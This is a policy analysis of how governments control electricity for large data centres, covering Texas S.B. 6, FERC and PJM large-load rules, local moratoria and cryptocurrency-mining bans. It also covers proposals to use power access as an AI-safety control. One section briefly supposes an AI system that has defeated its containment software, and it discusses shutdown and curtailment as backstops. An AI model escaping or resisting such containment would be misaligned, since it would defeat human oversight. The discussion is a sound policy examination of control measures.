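The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, applies to anyone who wants a new or larger grid connection for a site that would draw more than 75 megawatts. The state's Public Utility Commission may lower that threshold. To deter the speculative requests that fill the connection queue, the law requires applicants to pay at least $100,000 for the first grid study, show that they control the land, and disclose any similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead them to withdraw this one.

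The law also covers sites that are already running. When power is short and ERCOT has used almost every reserve it can buy, it can tell the utility to make a large customer either start its backup generators or cut its use. If the shortage gets worse, ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers, as it did in February 2021. Utilities must now plan how to include new high-voltage customers in these cuts and install any equipment needed before those customers connect. Some industrial customers and gas facilities that the state classes as critical are exempt.

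A data centre can comply with an order to cut its grid use by switching to backup generators, which keep its chips running. This suits a law meant to free up power for other users, but it would not help an official who wanted to interrupt a training run.

S.B. 6 also covers some on-site power. If a new data centre wants to take electricity directly from a power plant that was already registered with ERCOT in September 2025, ERCOT has 120 days to study the plan. The commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. If the commission misses the deadline, the plan counts as approved. A developer who builds a new plant for its own use doesn't need this approval.

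In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission to make data centres pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). On 3 August he ordered an audit of every data centre in ERCOT's connection process. The Office's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) announced that no project could move forward until the audit was complete and that ERCOT would refuse to connect any that failed to comply. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT responded the same day by suspending its first group study of large customers and ceasing to approve the switch-on of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more.

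On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) lists his reasons as grid reliability and security, household bills and local water supplies. This second halt could affect projects that the grid pause missed, because the agency issues air-pollution permits and an off-grid site with its own gas plant normally needs one. In October two campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

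Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until lawmakers passed stricter rules. Within two weeks the environmental agency was issuing permits again, although ERCOT had not published its findings. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that one of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. On 28 November there was still no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's full report was due on 10 December, and Hinojosa takes office in January.

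ERCOT's audit asked developers more than 250 questions, including about their effects on nearby communities, the tax breaks they receive and the resources they need. Projects making up 95% of the audit answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers on energy, water, noise and location. By 3 December, only six projects had indicated they were open to it. Developers will apparently tell a grid operator a lot when their connection depends on it, provided the answers stay private.

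### Federal rules and their limits

While Texas was pausing connections, the federal government was trying to speed them up. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC, which regulates the transmission of electricity between states, to accelerate the connection of large customers, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). In June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority, which do not include ERCOT, to justify or rewrite their rules for such customers.

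These orders did not themselves change any rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. States still decide who may sell electricity to a large customer, on what terms, and where the customer may build, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC orders regional grid operators to justify or reform tariff provisions* (2026).

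That division of authority soon stopped PJM, a grid operator, from curtailing large new customers first if they did not bring enough new generation with them. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October 2026 because it thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). PJM kept only parts of the plan, including a registry of large customers.

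In an emergency, PJM can't cut off data centres before homes and hospitals, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power first once voluntary cuts have run out, but he wants state regulators to write that rule.

In November PJM proposed a voluntary version. Customers could connect sooner if they accepted curtailment under certain conditions and proved that they could cut their use within five minutes. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a first failure to follow a curtailment order would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. At the capital cost in Epoch AI's model, 120 days without power would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt site about $2.5 billion. PJM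 asked FERC to let most of the proposal take effect on 16 March 2027.

The other operators' proposals vary. The Southwest Power Pool, for example, wants to offer a service that cuts a customer's supply to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. New England's operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply. If FERC accepts these rules, many large data centres will have to be able to cut their draw from the grid quickly. The equipment for this could also carry out orders given for other reasons, but the proposed rules let operators use it only to manage the grid.

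### Cities, counties and the courts

Local governments rarely withhold electricity directly, but they control land use. A moratorium usually suspends zoning or building approvals, sometimes water service, and less often electrical service. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) predicts that courts will strike down almost any permanent ban on a lawful use of land, which is why opponents of data centres ask for pauses instead. There is little case law so far.

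Loudoun County in Northern Virginia came close to refusing power to a particular site in September 2026, when its board turned down a substation for planned data centres. The zoning rules already allowed the data centres, but they could not operate without the substation. The owner, OX LLC, sued, claiming that the board relied on reasons outside the zoning ordinance, including grid policy. A second company sued over a refused change to its building plan, and together they want $344 million, according to Fox 5 DC's *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*. The county has since paused data-centre applications for ten months.

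The results of such lawsuits are mixed:

- In Missouri, a judge refused in November to suspend Springfield's moratorium because the developer had not shown irreparable harm. Developers had won an injunction against Benton County a month earlier, as KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026) reports.
- Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium in May and repealed it after a company sued in federal court. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) takes the retreat as a sign that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects.
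- In Logan County, Illinois, the local state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid less than two months after the county board had approved it, according to Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*.
- A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge but left it free to sue again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

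A 2025 Phoenix ordinance requires a special permit for each data centre, and a developer that bought land in 2021 is claiming more than $54 million in lost property value. Arizona law makes governments compensate owners when a new land-use rule reduces the value of their property, unless the rule protects public health. KJZZ's *Court* (2026) reports that a judge let the claim go ahead and set a hearing on the health question for 17 November. A city that refused a data centre because of the AI models inside it would face the same test and would have to prove a much less familiar kind of danger.

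### Ireland, Singapore and the European Union

Ireland's regulator requires new data centres, unlike other large customers, to provide their own renewable and dispatchable generation if they want to connect to the grid. Dispatchable generation is generation that the operator can turn up on demand. Singapore's government rations data centre capacity by inviting applications for a limited amount. The current round offers at least 200 megawatts, and the government may award more to projects that use new kinds of green energy.

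Singapore gives officials more choice than any American rule described here, because they compare applicants and decide which may build. They could add a question about AI safety to the application form without creating a new kind of control. But a developer who disliked the question could build elsewhere, and 200 megawatts shared among several winners would be too little for the largest training runs.

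The EU has the lowest reporting threshold. Anyone running a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough to power fewer than five of today's Nvidia racks, must report each year to a European database. The reports cover energy and water use, waste heat and services to the grid, but not what the computers are used for.

### What the rules ask about computing

None of these rules makes a data centre's power depend on which AI models it trains or runs. Some do single out computing as a type of customer, as the Irish policy and the Texas pause did. PJM has also proposed rules for "large computational loads", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). They cover how equipment behaves during a grid disturbance, and PJM wants them because of an incident in July 2026. They would apply equally to a site that answers search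 queries and one that trains a frontier model. Only rules for cryptocurrency miners, such as those of the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, depend on the kind of calculation.

Texas is preparing a standard contract for large customers that comes closer to what a safety rule would need. As drafted, it requires customers to disclose their energy and water use and lets ERCOT and commission staff audit what they report. Officials could add questions about AI, but they would first need a legal basis, because S.B. 6 concerns the grid and its costs.

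### Adding AI safety to the conditions

Some writers on AI safety want to put these powers to a new use, helping to control AI alongside tests of models and controls inside AI companies. They argue that a control on electricity could fail for different reasons than those safeguards, so having both is safer. An AI system that had defeated the software meant to contain it would still depend on power, cooling, fuel and people. It might have to wait until it had secured them, and its operators might notice in the meantime.

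The proposal follows a data centre from its first request for power through its working life.

1. Disclosure: the operator reports who owns the site, who its main customers are, whether it will train or serve frontier models, and which foreign users can reach it.
2. Verification: outside auditors check these claims, the site's security, and whether its shutdown procedures work.
3. Conditional access: the answers affect whether the site gets a connection, how large it is, how soon it comes, and whether the supply is guaranteed.
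4. Continuing monitoring: the operator reports new chips, new kinds of model and new customers, and renews its certification from time to time.
5. Emergency curtailment: officials can cut power to a named site if a competent authority certifies that it is plausibly and materially enabling a serious threat. The rules set time limits and require a review afterwards.
6. Physical shutdown: the site has controls that people can operate by hand, independent of the software that runs the data centre.
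7. Private generation: the same duties cover backup generators and on-site power plants, so that a site can't avoid them by leaving the grid.

Disclosure and verification look the most practical, because many developers answered the Texas survey. The fourth step would fill a gap, because neither S.B. 6 nor PJM's registry requires a new study when an owner installs better chips on the same grid connection.

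Emergency curtailment would need a new legal trigger. ERCOT can cut a data centre's power when electricity is short, and California's utilities can switch off lines that might start a wildfire. Some building codes come closer to what the proposal needs, since they let officials disconnect a building to remove an immediate danger to life or property. But those powers are meant for hazards such as fire, and they probably would not cover a data centre whose models were attacking computers elsewhere, because the danger would not be at the site.

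### The objections

Supporters of the proposal raise most of the objections themselves. The most serious one in the United States is jurisdiction. FERC would not let PJM decide which customers to cut first, even to keep the grid reliable, which is a grid operator's main job. It would probably be less willing to let an operator sort customers by the AI models they run. A state could do this more easily, especially Texas, whose grid operator answers to the state's own commission, but the rule would apply only within that state.

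Even a government with clear authority would face developers who avoid its rules. S.B. 6 counts the load at each site separately, so a company with three 70-megawatt sites stays below the threshold at all of them, though each has enough power for a training run of 10^26 operations.

Developers can also avoid a grid rule by generating power on site, and the Texas permit halt suggests how a government could respond. Most off-grid gas plants need air-pollution permits, so the agency that grants them can delay a site that never applies for a grid connection. But the agency has to base its decision on pollution. A site running on solar panels and batteries might not need such a permit, and a developer can also move to another country.

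Backup power makes an emergency cut less certain to work, because the site's generators would start when the utility cut the supply. The order would have to cover the generators as well, and someone on site would have to obey it. If the operator refused, police could stop diesel deliveries, and the generators would eventually run out of fuel. A site with its own gas plant could keep running until officials closed the pipeline.

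Cutting a data centre's power can also disrupt essential services, because the same building may host hospital records, payment systems or emergency services. Backup generators exist partly to protect these services, and an order to turn the generators off would remove that protection. Rosner's suggestion that data centres without critical functions should lose power first depends on knowing which ones those are, and the proposal would collect this information in advance. Operators could also put risky work on separate circuits. Some already plan for partial cuts. Google, for example, has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centres' power use by up to one gigawatt at critical times.

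Training is easier to interrupt than a service that people are using. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a planned power cut does little more than delay them. A sudden power cut could damage equipment or destroy evidence that investigators need.

The Texas pause suggests that abuse is a realistic danger. A governor started it with a directive, it applied to every project regardless of merit, and half of it ended after he lost an election, before the audit's findings were public. An official who could cut power to one company's data centre could threaten a company that supported a rival or hosted unwelcome speech. A list of each site's customers would also be useful for surveillance. The proposal's time limits, logs and reviews would help, as would quick access to a court, but a threat may work without a formal order for a court to review.

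The last objection is that energy regulators know little about AI. Supporters answer that utilities already rely on other people's judgement, for example by waiting for an electrical or fire inspector to approve a building before connecting it. A utility could likewise wait for a certificate from an AI safety authority. This seems right, but the electricity rules could be no better than that authority, and none of the laws described here creates one. If a government had an authority able to inspect AI sites and judge their models, it might prefer to license the developers directly. Withholding electricity would then serve as a penalty for developers who ignored the licence.

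### The case for faster approvals

Many officials instead want to connect data centres faster. FERC says its June orders deliver "speed-to-power", which it considers critical to national security, the global AI race and bringing factories back to the United States. PJM has told FERC that its new process should be twice as fast as the current one, with a single 12-month study of the data centre and the power plant that will serve it. On this view, delay risks losing data centres, and the jobs and influence that come with them, to countries that connect them sooner.

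Safety conditions would work against that aim. An audit that held up a finished site would leave its owner paying for idle chips, and developers would consider that risk when choosing where to build. Supporters of the proposal accept this and want to speed up ordinary cases with standard forms, confidential reporting and fast approval for sites that can answer the questions. These measures would shorten the delay but not remove it, because someone would still have to check the answers. The sites that most worry safety officials would take the longest.

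Developers accept conditions in order to avoid a long wait for a connection. If FERC and the grid operators succeed in shortening the queue, governments will be able to ask for less in exchange for a place at the front of it. Officials could still refuse a connection outright, but in most of the United States that would take a state government willing to turn away projects that neighbouring states want.

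## Cryptocurrency mining as a test of control through electricity

Governments have already tried to control one kind of computing, cryptocurrency mining, through its electricity. Miners fill warehouses with specialised chips that use a lot of power, and since 2018 governments have banned miners, disconnected them or charged them a separate tariff. Electricity is already the main cost of mining, and some people expect it to become the main cost of AI too.

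### Why electricity dominates the cost of mining

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, issues new coins about every ten minutes to the first miner who finds a number that passes a mathematical test. Miners can find the number only by guessing, so their machines make trillions of guesses, called hashes, each second. The test gets harder when miners add machines and easier when they switch machines off, so new coins appear at the same rate however much computing miners do.

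Bitcoin miners first used ordinary processors, then graphics cards. Since 2013 they have used application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which only calculate Bitcoin's hashes.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed 49 companies that together ran 48% of the Bitcoin network's computing power in June 2024. Electricity made up 81.1% of their cash operating costs, at a median price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That share leaves out the cost of the machines, so it isn't comparable with the 7% in Epoch AI's model of an AI data centre. The report estimates that mining requires an investment of $0.24 million to $1.2 million per megawatt, depending on how efficient the machines are. A megawatt of machines running all year uses about $394,000 of electricity at the median price, and other running costs add about $92,000. At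 the capital recovery factor Epoch AI uses for servers, the investment adds $58,000 to $288,000 a year. With the investment included, electricity makes up between 51% and 72% of the annual cost.

The difference between mining and AI is even larger in watts per dollar. Mining equipment draws 830 to 4,200 watts per $1,000 invested, compared with 48 watts per $1,000 of AI hardware in Epoch AI's model.

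Mining machines are cheap because of how Bitcoin pays miners. Miners share a fixed number of new coins, so each machine earns less when others add machines. Between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, the price of a bitcoin rose 13-fold, but the computation needed to win each round grew more than eightfold, and the number of new coins in each round fell by three quarters. As a result, a unit of computing power earned 60% less a day in dollars at the end of that period than at the start.

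By the end of 2024, a mining machine of roughly average efficiency earned about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity at the median price took 4.5 cents, and other running costs took about one cent. The remaining 2.5 cents comes to roughly $210 a year for each kilowatt the machine draws. Buyers won't pay much for a machine that earns so little and that nobody wants for any other purpose.

Mining reached this cost structure because miners compete for a fixed reward. Chips were still becoming more efficient, with the energy needed per hash falling 31% in the two years to June 2024. AI compute has no fixed reward, since better models can bring in new customers, so cheaper chips alone would not give AI the same cost structure.

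Miners have thin margins, so they go where power is cheap. At the end of 2024, the average machine lost money at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while at 4 cents even a machine that used 50% more energy per hash than average earned enough to cover its electricity. Three quarters of the companies that answered a question about old machines said that they repurpose, sell or donate them. A machine that is no longer profitable in one country can therefore keep running in another.

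### China's ban

China did about 75% of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019, when the Cambridge centre began collecting data. Beijing announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency in May 2021 to control financial risk, according to Fortune (2021), and banned mining in June. The figures below for June to September 2021 come from CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). The last figure is from the data provider Hashrate Index, as reported in South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025).

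| Date | China's share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The zeros are misleading, since miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge centre located miners through mining pools, which combine the work of many machines and share the rewards. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* explains that some Chinese miners seem to have used overseas proxies to make their machines appear to be abroad, until they thought it was safe to stop hiding.

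But much of the early fall was real, because a proxy can't hide a drop in the whole network's computing power. The network's power dropped 38% in June 2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that Chinese miners had stopped at the same time. The ban therefore worked within weeks, at least for a while.

China's ban did not reduce world mining for long. With 38% of the network's computing power gone and the mining puzzle made easier to solve, each remaining machine would earn about 60% more coins, which gave miners elsewhere a reason to expand. The network's computing power recovered by 20% over July and August 2021 as some Chinese machines resumed mining abroad, and it had set a new record by April 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the United States had the largest share of world mining by January 2022, at 37.8%.

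These figures cannot show how much of the initial fall came from power companies disconnecting mines and how much from miners obeying the law. Mining is still illegal in China, so its recovery is better evidence of what electricity suppliers failed to prevent. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, preliminary Cambridge estimates put world mining at about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025. If Chinese machines were as efficient as the average, China's 14% share would be about 27 terawatt-hours a year, or a steady draw of about three gigawatts. That is about three times what the Abilene site needs.

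Some of these miners may generate their own power. The rest buy it from suppliers that don't know what their customers do or don't mind. Three gigawatts is only about 0.3% of China's electricity use, and miners can spread it over many small sites. The South China Morning Post attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a data centre boom in energy-rich provinces.

### Kazakhstan's cut-offs

Many Chinese miners moved to neighboring Kazakhstan, which has cheap coal power. By August 2021 it was the world's second-largest Bitcoin producer, according to Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022). *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* reports that the country's electricity use, which normally grows 1–2% a year, rose 8% in 2021. Power surges and local outages followed. By early January 2022 the government was registering miners.

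The national grid operator, KEGOC, then cut off the miners' electricity. In a memo dated 21 January, KEGOC said the planned supply to miners was "completely canceled" from 24 to 31 January, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). Allcom's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down Crypto Mining Farms Till February* reports that all 69 registered mining companies got a letter. But Neftegaz.RU reported that Alan Dorjiyev, who led the miners' trade association, said KEGOC had stopped supplying miners as early as 17 January, and that his association estimated their losses at around $1 million a day.

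Disconnecting registered miners was quick, but it did not prevent a blackout on 25 January, which hit southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan for about 12 hours. According to Forkast, KEGOC blamed an emergency imbalance in the three countries' shared power system. The miners denied responsibility.

The order covered all registered miners in the country, and KEGOC gave them at most three days' notice. A register makes such an order easy to carry out, but the letters reached only registered companies. The authorities would first have had to find any operator who had stayed off the register.

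The number of miners who left Kazakhstan is harder to establish. The country had 13.2% of world mining in January 2022 and 2.6% of the activity in the Cambridge centre's 2024 survey, but these figures are not comparable because American companies were much more likely to answer the survey. The centre still expects that Kazakhstan's restrictions, though milder than China's, changed where miners work.

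### Québec's separate tariff

Québec has abundant hydropower, and cryptocurrency miners began to approach its government-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, in large numbers. Jonathan Côté, a spokesman for the utility, told The Narwhal that the miners would quickly have used up all the available capacity. Hydro-Québec would then have had to buy more electricity on the market and raise everyone's rates.

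Hydro-Québec stopped approving new mines in 2018, according to The Logic. In July of that year, the provincial energy regulator extended a deterrent rate for mining to towns that run their own networks, though not to power they were already supplying to miners, according to the law firm Langlois' *Cryptocurrency Mining*. APPrO Magazine's *Hydro-Quebec seeking 300MW for blockchain mining* reports that the utility later offered miners a fixed block of 300 megawatts through a call for proposals. In November 2022, Hydro-Québec asked the regulator to suspend allocation of the remaining power reserved for miners.

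The tariff, Rate CB, applies to customers with at least 50 kilowatts of mining equipment. During a curtailment period, a miner has to cut the demand covered by the tariff to 5% of its recent peak. Hydro-Québec's *Québec's blockchain industry* says that the utility may order this on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Miners also need the provincial government's authorisation, and Hydro-Québec charges more for electricity used in mining without it. If a customer asks for a connection for another purpose and the utility discovers within five years that the site is used for mining, different connection costs apply.

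Québec thus limited the scale of mining and gained control over when miners could run, without banning mining. The tariff defines mining as the use of electricity to run equipment "dedicated to cryptographic calculations" that validate blockchain transactions. Inspectors can easily apply this definition by looking at the equipment, because a mining ASIC does nothing else.

The Narwhal expected miners to look for power in other provinces. There are no good figures on how many did, but Canada as a whole had 6.5% of the world's mining in January 2022, more than Russia. Miners also don't have to move as far to avoid a provincial limit as they do to avoid a national ban.

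In February 2026 Hydro-Québec proposed raising the electricity price for miners and creating a new rate for large data centres (*A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains*, 2026). BriefGlance's *Québec's Green Energy Premium* reports that miners would pay an average of 19.5 Canadian cents (about 14 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and that data centres would pay double what large customers pay now. At the end of 2024 only the newest mining machines earned as much as 14 US cents per kilowatt-hour, so the proposal could close most mines.

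### What carries over to AI

All three governments could act quickly against large customers they knew about. China's ban shut down much of the network's mining within weeks, KEGOC needed days, and Hydro-Québec needs two hours. An AI campus is at least as easy to identify. Disconnecting it would be no harder technically, unless it has its own generators.

Closing AI data centres could also move computing abroad, though for a different reason than in mining. When one AI data centre closes, the others do not automatically earn more, as miners do. But if a government closed enough of them, compute would become scarcer and its price would rise, giving owners elsewhere more reason to build.

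Québec's definition would be harder to copy for AI. Regulators could write a tariff for AI chips, which are also specialised, but it would cover AI in general, because the same GPUs run dangerous training and other AI work.

The mining record is also a poor guide to how willing governments would be to restrict electricity for AI. Miners brought little that the governments of China, Kazakhstan and Québec wanted, so those governments could accept losing them. But governments compete for AI data centres. The Logic points out that the jobs argument is nearly the same for mining and AI, since most of the work ends when construction does, yet Hydro-Québec turned miners away while welcoming AI.

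### Where AI differs

The economics of the two industries are far apart, as the Cambridge centre's figures and Epoch AI's model show.

| | Bitcoin mining | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Investment per megawatt | $0.24–1.2 million | $38–40 million |
| Revenue per megawatt-hour | $80–151 | $1,600–4,000 |
| Electricity price that makes running machines unprofitable | About 8–15 cents per kWh | More than $1 per kWh |
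| When a site stops | Other miners earn its coins | Its work is lost or delayed |

An electricity price that drives miners out would hardly affect AI developers. Governments could curb mining just by raising the tariff, as Québec is proposing, but to curb AI they would have to refuse to supply the power.

AI developers also lose much more from an interruption than mining companies do. Mining companies sell grid operators and utilities the option to cut their power use, and 57% of those in the Cambridge survey reduced their load at some point in 2023. During the Texas heatwave that August, Riot Platforms cut its use by more than 84,000 megawatt-hours and received about $24 million in power credits, or roughly $285 per megawatt-hour. That is nearly twice what even the newest mining machines earned per megawatt-hour at the end of 2024, but less than a fifth of what AI compute earns.

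A miner that shuts down no longer pays for electricity, its largest cost. If a one-gigawatt AI site shut down, its owner would still pay all the other costs, about $270 million over the 300 hours of interruption a year that Québec's tariff allows. Kazakhstan's miners estimated their losses at $1 million a day, which is about what the AI site would cost its owner every hour. The threat of a cut-off is therefore much stronger against an AI developer, but the developer also has much more reason to sue, lobby or install generators, which few miners could afford.

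Miners can move more easily than AI operators because their machines are self-contained boxes that need little more than power, air and an internet connection. Moving was still costly for those who left China, and some may never have recovered their machines. AI chips are just as portable, but they need a building with liquid cooling and fast networks wherever they go. In Epoch AI's model, the building and its equipment cost about $14 billion per gigawatt.

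Each mining machine also works independently, so China's miners can hide three gigawatts in small sites. Developers can't spread the chips in a training run as widely. Companies that only run finished models could spread out their chips, and China's experience suggests that officials would have trouble finding them.

Mining sites can also become AI sites. Core Scientific, a mining company, agreed to provide about 500 megawatts of infrastructure for the AI cloud company CoreWeave, using data centres and power contracts it already had, while CoreWeave supplies the chips. The deal should bring in $8.7 billion over 12 years, or about $165 per megawatt-hour, which is more than mining earns. Few mines can convert so easily, because AI needs better cooling, faster networks and more backup equipment. But a utility that approved power for mining might be supplying a frontier AI developer a few years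 later.
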